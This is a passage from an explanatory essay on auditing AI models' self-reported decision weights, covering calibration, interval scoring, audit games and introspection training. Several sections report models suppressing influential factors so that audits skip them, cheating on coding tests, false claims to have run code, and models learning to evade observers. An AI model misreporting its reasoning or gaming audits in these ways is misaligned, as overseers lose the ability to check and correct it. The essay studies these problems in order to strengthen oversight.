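The researchers also had the models rewrite the texts to emphasise some reasons and play down others, and used the regressions to predict the new probabilities. The average squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, compared with at least 0.116 for always guessing 0.5. But always guessing 0.5 is a weak baseline. The rewritten texts were similar to the originals, so repeating the original probability might have done as well as the regressions, and the researchers didn't include that comparison.

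People also judged whether each reason pushed the answer in the direction they expected. Agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 on the three main tasks and from 0.46 to 0.70 on medical cases, where three specialists agreed with one another at 0.635. This agreement measures how plausible the reasons are, not whether they influenced the original answer.

LAMP doesn't try to measure a factor's true weight, and it states that it doesn't test whether the factors are causally correct. In the main experiment, the text stays the same and only the stated weights change, so the method measures how a model reacts to being told what to emphasise. A loan model that used age could list only income and debt, respond sensibly when the auditor changed those two weights, and pass.

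### Noise in the reference

An auditor's measurements of the chosen reference still contain errors. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's five weights from only 16 decisions. To get more from each decision, they used the probability the model gave option A instead of its final choice, because a probability of 98% is more informative about the weights than one of 52%. They also averaged the reported weights over 24 prompts.

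An auditor who sees only the loan model's final choices needs more of them. If each factor's values are independent and spread evenly over their range, the standard error on the age weight is roughly 10 points with 100 choices, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about 2% of the time. With 50 choices, it would have the wrong sign about 8% of the time. When the sign is wrong, a truthful report would appear to contain a sign error.

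Random errors also lower the correlation between reported and revealed weights. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the errors in the two sets of weights are independent, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but increase both variances, so

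observed r = true r × √(reliability of revealed weights × reliability of reported weights)

Suppose the reliabilities are .8 and .9. Even a model whose underlying reports were perfect would then reach a correlation of only about .85, the square root of .8 × .9. GPT-4o's observed correlation of .74 after report training would correspond to a true correlation of about .87 (.74/.85). Under the assumptions used earlier for sign errors, 16% of the signs would still be wrong, compared with 23.5% at a correlation of .74.

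These reliabilities are illustrative, but an auditor can estimate the real ones. For revealed weights, the auditor splits the choices into two halves, estimates the weights from each half and correlates the two sets of weights. If the correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is about 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of .67 implies a reliability of .80.

An overseer shouldn't always correct for both kinds of noise. Errors in the revealed weights come from the auditor, but a model that gives a different weight each time someone asks has a defect, and an overseer who asks once will get one of those unreliable answers. Correcting only for errors in the revealed weights would raise .74 to .83 in this example.

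Comparing revealed weights with planted ones limits how much of a model's reporting error can be attributed to noise in the revealed weights. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's revealed weights correlated with the planted ones at .84. Noise in the revealed weights would have lowered that correlation, so their reliability must be at least .84², or .71. Before GPT-4o was trained to report its weights, its reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at .54. Correcting for noise in the revealed weights could raise this to .64 at most, so most of the gap between .54 and a perfect correlation must have another cause.

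### How to choose a reference

Planted preferences are the best way to find out which reference a model's reports follow, but existing experiments used preferences that add up, and the references largely agree on those. Researchers could instead train one model to approve applicants who meet both of two conditions and another to approve those who meet either, then ask each model how much the conditions mattered. If the second model rated both conditions at zero, its reports would follow removal effects. If it rated them highly, an auditor would know not to score such reports against single-factor changes.

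For an ordinary model, the auditor can compare the report with several references. Some errors show up whichever reference the auditor uses. In the borderline loan decision, for example, a report that age helped applicant A contradicts the regression weight, the change in probability and the Shapley value. If the references disagree with one another, the auditor should look for interactions between factors before concluding that the report is wrong.

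The auditor can also remove much of the ambiguity by describing the experiment in the question. For example, the auditor can replace "How heavily did you weigh debt?", which could mean any of the five references, with "If this applicant's debt had been high and nothing else had changed, how likely is it that you would have refused the loan?", which means only one. A model that approves anyone with either a high income or low debt can truthfully answer 0% for an applicant who has both, and 100% when the auditor asks about a low income and high debt together.

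## Whether a model should state its uncertainty about its own weights

A reported weight of 0 for age can reflect either confidence that age made no difference or complete uncertainty about its effect, and the number alone doesn't show which. Atkinson and colleagues averaged each reported weight over many prompts, which discarded even the spread between answers. No published study appears to have asked models for intervals around their own weights and scored those intervals, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

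A model that gives intervals might answer "-40 to 10, with 90% confidence" for age. Its 90% intervals are calibrated if 90% of them contain the reference weight. The model and the reference must use the same units, or an interval can miss because of scale alone. The auditor could tell the model to count its largest weight as 100, or ask for an interval around a counterfactual effect instead. Noise in the reference also causes misses. If the revealed weight for age has a standard error of 10 points, intervals of this width that contain the true weight 90% of the time would contain the estimate only about 83% of the time.

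An auditor also needs many intervals to check calibration, and a loan model with five factors provides only five. Even if its 90% intervals contained the weight only 70% of the time, at least four of the five would contain it in 53% of audits. Researchers with five weights for each of 100 characters would have 500 intervals, enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

### Why calibration isn't enough

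Suppose an auditor asks a model for the direction of 200 weights and its confidence in each, and 150 of the directions are right. If the model reports 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the auditor find the 50 mistakes.

Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, separates these two qualities:

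Brier score = reliability - resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, the auditor groups the directions by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and the share of its directions that were correct, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share correct. Uncertainty is the overall share correct times one minus that share, which here is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.188.

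In the table, 95 of the first 100 directions are right and 55 of the other 100.

| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for all | 0 | 0 | .188 |
| 95% for the first 100, 55% for the rest | 0 | .040 | .148 |
| 95% for all | .040 | 0 | .228 |
| 99% for the first 100, 90% for the rest | .062 | .040 | .210 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but it states higher confidence in the directions it is more likely to get right. An auditor who knew its record could read 99% as 95% and 90% as 55%, which would give the second row's score. If a model always states the same confidence, no such correction can show which directions are more reliable.

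Resolution isn't enough on its own either. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a classifier that is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. That classifier's reliability term is 1, the worst possible value.

Many studies of confidence instead report expected calibration error. Researchers sort statements into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. The model that always says 75% gets a perfect 0. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) argues more generally that methods which assess only calibration don't measure how much information a forecast contains.

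The choice of bins can also change the result. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to half of its statements, of which 80% are correct, and 90% confidence to the other half, of which 70% are correct. With a single bin the errors cancel and the calibration error is 0, but with two bins it is .20. Small bins can produce apparent error even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With ten statements per bin, all assigned 80% confidence, the expected error from chance alone would be about .10.

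### Scoring an interval

The interval score combines width and accuracy in one number. For a 90% interval from l to u,

interval score = (u - l) + 20 × distance from the interval to the reference

The score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times its distance from the reference, and lower scores are better. The distance is 0 if the interval contains the reference. The multiplier of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the share of cases in which a 90% interval may miss. The true weight for age is -20, so the interval from -40 to 10 contains it and scores 50, its width. An interval from 15 to 25 is only 10 points wide but misses by 35, so it scores 10 + 20 × 35 = 710.

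This score rewards honesty. Raising the upper end by one point always loses the model 1 point, and gains it 20 if the weight lies above the interval, so the model should raise it only if it thinks the chance of this is more than one in 20. The best upper end is therefore the value that the model thinks the weight has a 5% chance of exceeding, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end. The auditor should ask for these two values rather than for the shortest interval that has a 90% chance of containing the weight, because no score can elicit the shortest interval, according to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022).

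A model could also give a whole probability distribution for a weight. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares this distribution with the reference y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) - 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the model gives to the weight being x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the reference is x or less and 0 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the CRPS as strictly proper. When a model reports only a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so an auditor can use it to compare models that state their uncertainty with models that don't.

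The table gives scores for six reports on age. For the interval score, a bare number counts as an interval of zero width. For the CRPS, each interval is the middle 90% of a normal distribution.

| Report on age | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| -40 to 10 | 50 | 4.2 |
| -100 to 100 | 200 | 16.8 |
| 15 to 25 | 710 | 38.3 |
| Bare -20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare 0 | 400 | 20 |
| Bare +20 | 800 | 40 |

On both scores, a model that has no information about its age weight does better by stating its uncertainty as an interval from -100 to 100 than by reporting 0. A model that can identify the weight exactly does better by reporting that single number than by giving any interval.

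The interval score penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the CRPS does. The interval from 15 to 25 scores 14 times as badly as the one from -40 to 10 on the interval score, but only nine times as badly on the CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions. The interval score is also easier to explain to an overseer, because it splits into a penalty for width and a penalty for missing on either side.

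### How informative models' stated confidence is

Models' intervals are usually much too narrow, at least on factual questions. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

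Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its intervals contain the answer more often. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals 64% of the time. The models in both studies are about a year old or older, and newer models may do better, given Opus's lead over Haiku.

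Both groups largely corrected the problem with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals need to be. On 30% of the responses, Hobor and colleagues measured each error as a multiple of the interval's width. They then stretched the remaining intervals by the multiple needed to cover about 95% of those errors. The new intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model and dataset. Stretching every interval by the same multiple doesn't make the widths more informative, though. If a model's good and bad estimates had equally wide intervals, they still would afterwards.

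Models also give inconsistent confidence ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four answers, only one of which could be right, so the total should have been 100%. Depending on how confidence was measured, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the model had proposed the answer and about 135% to 243% when a user had. An auditor could run a similar check on weights without knowing their true values, by asking in separate conversations how likely it is that age counted in favour, against or not at all, and seeing whether the three probabilities total 100%.

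*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that DeepSeek and o3-Mini became better calibrated when they reasoned about their own uncertainty, but Claude became significantly worse calibrated. Training may be more dependable than this kind of reflection. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence after answering, and found that this sharpened a confidence-related structure the model already had.

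### Confidence about a model's own workings

A model that has learned how far to trust its factual answers might still be unable to judge how far to trust the weights it reports. Researchers can train it on thousands of factual questions with known answers, but to train it on questions about its own decisions, they first have to measure or instil the correct weights. Factual questions also contain clues about how hard they are. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so that they had to act on their confidence instead of stating it. Their choices followed an internal confidence signal only weakly, with partial correlations of at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and relied heavily on how difficult the question looked. That clue is missing from a question like "How heavily did age count?", which looks equally difficult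 whether or not the model knows the answer.

Some evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence relates to the quality of its self-reports. Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, and asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The normalised gain in prediction was about 37% for high confidence, 32% for medium and 11% for low. The same ratings didn't indicate whether the model's answer was correct, since accuracy was 57.3% at high confidence and 67.8% at low. However, models chose "low" in only 2% of cases, and the smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. A model close to switching answers may be both unsure and hard to predict, so the result could occur without the model having any insight into its explanation.

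In a more direct test of whether models could detect changes to their own computation, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models while they processed a question, then asked them whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs, the activity was left unaltered. Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a real case gets a higher score than a sham case, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. No model reliably did better, and the pooled result from the largest test, with 11,216 pairs of runs, was 0.5007.

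The models' internal activity contained information about the change: simple classifiers that read this activity in two of the models detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After training to report such changes, a version of one of these models correctly classified all 100 real cases and all 100 sham cases.

That model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered "no change" in every usable trial before the training. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.858 in the sham runs and 0.620 after a real change, and this confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. A loan model might similarly report a weight of 0 for age every time, but with less confidence when age had mattered, a difference that an auditor who collected only the weights would miss.

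The result is suggestive at best. Ferrara selected it as the largest of eight estimates without correcting for the selection. The 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, also treats every trial as independent, although the 96 sham trials came from 24 questions. Ferrara ran each question four times at temperature 0, so the repeats probably added little information. If each question counted once, the interval would be about twice as wide and would reach 0.5. The alteration may also have disrupted the model's processing in general and made it less sure of any answer.

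### Objections to asking for intervals

Asking for two more numbers takes little effort, but one objection is that correcting overconfident intervals requires weights the auditor has already measured. An auditor who has measured the loan model's weights has little need for the model's intervals. The auditor could use weights from other decisions instead, but a correction that works for choices between refrigerators may not work for loans.

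Epstein and colleagues suggest a method that needs no known answers. They hypothesise that a model draws on only a random subset of its beliefs each time it answers, which would explain why its intervals are too narrow. They prove that, if this is true, an auditor can correct the intervals by asking the same question many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Researchers could easily test this on models with instilled weights.

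Another objection is that models will hedge by giving very wide intervals. The interval score discourages this by penalizing width, so an interval of -100 to 100 scores four times as badly as one of -40 to 10. Most existing measures give no credit for justified doubt. In one self-driving dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for explanations that express uncertainty. To check GPT-5.2's explanation, they would have had to repeat the question and see whether its choice varied. They suggest comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the observer's predictions.

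Overseers may also ignore the intervals, or read "-40 to 10" as "about -15". A fixed rule would avoid relying on their judgment. For example, the auditor could test any forbidden factor whose interval extends below -5 or above +5. Both -40 to 10 and 15 to 25 would trigger a test, although the second gets the direction wrong. An interval from -2 to 2 would not, so the rule would miss a model that confidently but wrongly reported ignoring age. Since models' intervals so often exclude the correct answer on factual questions, the auditor should also test some of the factors that models confidently report as irrelevant.

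## Whether a score still works once models are rewarded for it

Most of these studies did not reward models for high scores. If a developer uses the score as a reward in training, the choice of which factors to test affects what the model is rewarded for. A model can then score well by reporting an influential factor as unimportant, as long as that report leads testers to skip the factor.

### The verification game

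Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Counterfactual Brier Score, describe the problem as a game between an auditor and a model:

1. The auditor announces a scoring rule and an audit rule, which decides which factors to check.
2. The model makes a decision and reports the importance of each factor, from 0 to 1.
3. The auditor can't afford to check every factor, so the audit rule selects some of them.
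4. The auditor replaces each selected factor several times and measures its flip rate.
5. For each factor checked, the model loses the squared difference between its report and the flip rate. It loses nothing for the others.

Checking the factors that the model calls important seems a sensible use of a small budget. Under proportional auditing, the auditor divides k checks according to the report:

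expected checks on a factor = k × its reported importance / total reported importance

If the model reports 0.6 for income and 0.2 for age, income gets three-quarters of the checks.

Measurement noise lowers the score of even a truthful report, on average by Δ(1 - Δ)/n per check, where Δ is the true flip rate and n is the number of replacements. This is harmless when the auditor checks every factor. But under proportional auditing, the auditor never checks a factor with a reported importance of 0, so the model can avoid the loss by reporting 0.

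Suppose replacing income changes a loan decision half the time, and so does replacing age. With three replacements per check, the noise is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. A truthful report of 0.5 for both factors therefore receives a penalty of 0.083 per check, while a report of 0 for both receives no penalty because it leads to no checks.

Zhang and colleagues address this by choosing a share of the checks in advance and spreading them evenly over the factors, whatever the model reports. A silent model then gets only those checks, but its penalty on each is 0.5² + 0.083, or 0.333. The table gives the expected penalty, averaged over the whole budget of checks.

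| Share of checks fixed in advance | Truthful report | Silent report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | .083 | 0 |
| 10% | .083 | .033 |
| 25% | .083 | .083 |
| 50% | .083 | .167 |

Truth beats silence only if the auditor fixes more than 25% of the checks in advance. For m factors, where c is the noise for each one, the general formula is

required share = 1 / (1 + B), where B = (ΣΔ × ΣΔ²) / (m × ΣΔc)

Here B is (1 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.083), or 3. Making ten replacements per check instead of three would lower the required share to about 9%.

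### Hiding only one factor

The auditor could easily handle a report of all zeros by using the entire budget for random checks. Hiding a single factor is harder to prevent. Suppose that replacing income always changes the decision, so checks on income involve no noise, while replacing age changes it half the time. If the model truthfully reports 1 for income and 0.5 for age, a third of the checks go to age and the penalty is 0.028 per check. If it reports 0 for age instead, every check goes to income and there is no penalty.

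The auditor would have to fix more than 18% of the checks in advance for truth to beat this omission, although just over 4% would be enough for it to beat complete silence. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only complete silence. In their simulations, fixing 10% of the checks was also enough for truth to beat every partial distortion they tried, but it isn't enough in this example.

Their hiring example illustrates the incentive less well. They say a rational agent would report 0 for all five factors, since any positive report invites scrutiny. But the flip rates in that example are all 0 or 1, so there is no noise. A truthful model would report 1 for the job requirements and the question's framing, the auditor would check only those two factors, and the model would lose nothing. Reporting all 0s would therefore only match the truthful model's score, and if the auditor chose even a tiny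 share of the checks in advance, the truthful model would score higher.

### How an ideal agent responds

Zhang and colleagues used flip rates from 4,000 records of real models' answers to simulate an agent that looks for the report with the best expected score.

| Audit rule | Truthful | Suppressed | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
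| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks was meant to discourage models from omitting factors, but it also rewards them for reporting factors that have no effect. If a factor has no effect and the model reports p for it, a check earns the model the bonus minus p². With a bonus of 0.25, a report of 0.3 would earn 0.16 per check. In the simulation, the agent typically reported about 0.39 for factors that had no effect.

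The same figure, 63.1%, appears in two rows, which suggests that it is the share of factors with no effect. If so, the agent suppressed every influential factor under proportional auditing, and its only truthful reports were zeros for factors that had no effect. The results on social bias questions fit this reading. Merging five factors into two groups makes each group more likely to be influential, and it raised the suppression rate from 43.4% to 80.1%.

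Some of this suppression may come from ties. On StrategyQA, the researchers tested a fact by removing it from the input, with the models at temperature 0. Repeating the same removal should give the same answer, so the flip rate should be 0 or 1. An ideal agent would then gain nothing by hiding the fact.

When Zhang and colleagues fixed 10% of the checks in advance, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Changing the scoring rule made less difference. On a sample of 600 records, suppression rates under proportional auditing were 39.7% with both the Brier and logarithmic scores and 26.1% with the spherical score. With 10% of the checks fixed, the agent was truthful 98.4% of the time under all three. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by switching to another proper score alone.

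### How real models respond

The researchers also gave five language models a menu of reports, including the truth, all zeros and uniformly high numbers. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and the truth under auditing that didn't depend on the report. When the prompt described only the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.

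The first result is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown. In a further test, models played repeated rounds and saw their running total. Proportional auditing led to more suppression, most clearly when Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only about the direction of the effect.

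Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, so a model could learn to suppress factors during training without ever reasoning about the audit rule. Developers therefore shouldn't be reassured that models struggled to work out the best strategy from a description.

### Refunding the noise

The auditor could also remove the noise term, which gives models a reason to leave factors out. If D is the flip rate measured from n replacements, D(1 - D)/(n - 1) equals the noise term on average, so the auditor can subtract it from the penalty. For example, if one of three replacements changes the decision, the auditor subtracts (1/3 × 2/3)/2, or 0.11. A truthful report then has an expected penalty of zero, whichever factors the auditor checks. As long as every factor has some chance of being checked, any false report has a higher expected penalty, including one that leaves out only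 age.

This works only if the model can accurately predict its flip rates. When it can't do so for a factor, it loses points on average even if it reports its best estimate, and the refund doesn't cover that loss. The model could still raise its score by hiding the factors whose flip rates it predicts least accurately.

An overseer with a short list of forbidden factors can more simply check all of them every time. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving safety-critical factors a larger share of the fixed checks. In one of their records, a model's answer depended on a person's identity but its report gave identity an importance of 0, so proportional auditing would never have tested that factor.

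### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

*Self-CTRL* describes a training method that rewards a model when its explanations match its behaviour. The model describes its behaviour in one conversation and acts in another, so it can't copy one from the other. A scorer judges whether the description fits the action, and reinforcement learning then changes the description, the action or both.

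The first experiment is close to asking a model to report a weight. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name and probability of heads. The model also learned to state the probability for half of the coins, but saw only sequences of flips for the rest. The researchers then trained it on 40 of the flip-only coins, rewarding it for stating a probability that made its own flips likely, which amounts to a logarithmic score.

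They measured success with R², which here equals skill relative to always guessing the average, so it penalises errors of scale and shift. On the 40 coins, R² between stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from -0.23 to 0.65. On the ten coins kept out of this training, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins (0.62). The result is promising for rewarding self-reports with a proper score, although ten coins is a small test.

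In the second experiment, the model stated rules for handling sensitive requests, such as those involving discrimination or privacy. Eight copies of the model, prompted with different ethical outlooks, judged whether the model's responses followed those rules. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then predicted whether the original model would refuse 400 borderline requests. The table's figures for accuracy with explanations are calculated from the published gains.

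| What the training changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 70.6% | -.09 |
| Explanations | 73.2% | 94.9% | .81 |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | 72.3% | -.29 |

Training the behaviour made the model slightly easier to predict from its explanations, but normalised gain fell sharply because predictions made without explanations improved more. If accuracy without explanations had stayed at 73.0%, the gain would have been about -0.03. The same training cut the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, so a developer who looked only at the gain would have rejected a considerable improvement in safety. Normalised gain is a fair measure of explanations only while the behaviour stays fixed. Anyone who trains both the behaviour and the explanations should report accuracy with and without explanations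 separately.

Training the explanations also had a drawback. In one case, the model's explanation became more accurate because the rule it gave prohibited less. A user had asked the model to review applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle. The original model offered to help, even though its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. The trained model also offered to help, but its rule prohibited only extreme content, such as instructions for suicide or illegal explosives. All eight judges found the trained model's response consistent with its rule.

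Part of the gain of 0.81 could come from explanations that reveal how rarely the model refuses. To test this, researchers could give the observer the model's overall refusal rate first, then measure how much the explanations still add.

A reward for consistency can also favour vague statements. Early versions of the model often claimed to always follow the principle "be safe", which is compatible with almost any behaviour. The researchers reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions. With Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request, vague and precise rules still earned similar rewards, and predictions barely improved. Likewise, a loan model would need training cases in which age changes the decision. Otherwise, a report that omits age would earn the same reward as one that mentions it.

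### Training a separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the model a separate observer role instead of training the assistant to explain itself. The observer shares the assistant's parameters and has access to its internal activity, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Users never see these answers as part of the conversation, so training can reward the observer purely for accuracy.

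The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. In the first, the observer learned from examples to predict facts about the assistant's responses and to infer hidden instructions, such as "talk like a pirate", from their effects. In the second, it reasoned before answering and was rewarded for correct predictions. For some questions, it estimated how likely the assistant was to show a certain behaviour if the prompt were edited. The researchers ran the edited prompt repeatedly and graded the estimate with the Brier score. Other questions were multiple choice, with wrong options taken from other models' responses to the same prompt, so general knowledge of how chatbots respond wasn't enough to answer them. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

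The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as flattery, cheating on coding tests and false claims to have run code. They measured this with AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | .907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant | .877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | .864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | .828 |
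| Model trained to interpret internal activity | .796 |
| Asking the original assistant | .776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | .684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | .647 |

The best result came mostly from training on examples, which reached an AUROC of .904 without the Brier-scored stage. When the observer had to reason and then state a probability, the Brier-scored stage raised its AUROC from .719 to .823, which only matched GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read the transcripts. Some tests were also small, with only 40 cases for cheating on coding tasks.

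The researchers take the low scores of the two outside models as evidence that sharing the assistant's parameters helps. But both also did worse than an outside monitor with no such training, so they may just have been poor monitors. A fairer comparison would train each model on both its own behaviour and the other's.

Observer training also made the assistant easier to monitor by every other method. For example, the AUROC from asking it directly rose from .776 to .892. The researchers don't know whether its behaviour became more obvious or its self-reports improved. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. Training on reported weights carries the same risk. If a developer penalises a loan model whenever it reports using age, the model could learn to stop reporting age while still using it.

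### Rewarding truth without a reference

All these methods require someone to measure the model's behaviour. Peer prediction avoids this by rewarding answers that help predict other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing another participant's answer:

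score = ln(probability after) - ln(probability before)

The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. If the first participant's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the second participant's answer from 30% to 60%, the first participant scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second proof allows their beliefs to differ, within limits, if the pool is large and its members come from the same population, but neither proof covers collusion.

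In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using the same small model as an ordinary judge worked less well, and so did using a judge with 7 billion parameters.

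Factual questions suit this method because different models have some knowledge of the same facts. Two loan models may weigh age differently, so one model's report about itself may reveal nothing about the other. Copies of one model share the same age weight, but they probably also share the same misconceptions about it. If every copy reported the wrong sign for that weight, their reports could predict one another as well as accurate ones would. Outside models would be better peers if each had studied a different sample of the loan model's decisions, because they would have separate evidence about the same weight.

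*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) rewards explanations for improving someone else's forecast. Experts report a belief and their reasons for it, and a supervisor then makes a forecast. Once the outcome is known, each expert's reward is the improvement in the supervisor's logarithmic score. Giving reasons takes effort, so experts would leave them out if a number alone brought the same reward. Reporting beliefs and reasons truthfully is an equilibrium only if the supervisor commits to ignoring reports without reasons. An auditor could reward a model in the same way for improving predictions of its decisions, but would still need to observe those decisions.

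### Better self-knowledge or a better guess

Training might raise a model's score because the model learns about itself, or because it learns which answers the scorer usually accepts. A loan model trained on reports from many lenders could learn that income usually matters and age usually matters little, then report this regardless of how it makes its own decisions. Testing it on new applications wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same generic answer would still score well.

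One test is whether an outside model with the same training does equally well, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it did. Their trained models also improved on prompts from a different source, so they had learned something general about the behaviour, but nothing that required access to their own workings. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to report flip rates and found no consistent advantage for a model describing itself. A stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction.

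Some evidence points the other way. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, models' own explanations helped observers slightly more than other models' explanations did. Models' access to their own written reasoning could explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. An earlier study also found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models could. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later critique that attributed such results to similarity, because models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself.

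Another check is whether a simple classifier that sees only the question can match the model's score. If it can, the score is not evidence of self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) trained such classifiers on numerical representations of the input text, and they matched the models' performance on the self-report tasks it examined.

A more direct test is to change the model's behaviour without updating the explanations it is trained on. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training explanations all described the original model, but the model's behaviour drifted during training, so some no longer applied. A model that had only learned to imitate these explanations would have kept describing its old behaviour.

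On new questions where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. The researchers had also limited how far the behaviour could drift. Without that limit, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, with and without hints, but never trained it to explain those answers. Its explanations were right 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% on new nonsense questions. A model that had received the explanation training but not the nonsense answers predicted them only at chance. General knowledge can't explain this result, because nonsense questions have no sensible answers.

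The model may still have succeeded by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this self-simulation and distinguishes it from knowledge of how a decision came about. Self-simulation would be enough for an overseer who asks about counterfactual effects, but it would help less with a question like "How heavily did age count?", which doesn't specify a case to simulate.

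Plunkett and colleagues' report training passes a similar test. The instilled weights were random, so the model couldn't have improved by learning which preferences the researchers expected, but part of the improvement may have come from using the reporting scale more consistently. An auditor could adapt the test to a loan model by training a copy to favour older applicants, without training it on new reports, and then asking it again how age affects its decisions.

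## How accurate a report must be for oversight

Training can improve a model's reports, but how accurate they must be depends on the decision they will inform. Reports that miss a third of the forbidden factors might help an overseer choose which loans to review first, yet be a poor reason to stop reviewing the rest.

### What a report is worth to an overseer

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to decide whether a forecast is good enough. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century. Take a council that decides each night whether to grit its roads. Gritting has a cost, C, whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on an untreated road, the council suffers a loss, L. Without a forecast, its best policy is to grit every night or never, whichever is cheaper on average. A forecast is worth following only if it beats that policy:

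value = (cost without forecast - cost with forecast) / (cost without forecast - cost with perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. If the value is below 0, users should go back to the fixed policy, according to *Decisions decisions* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

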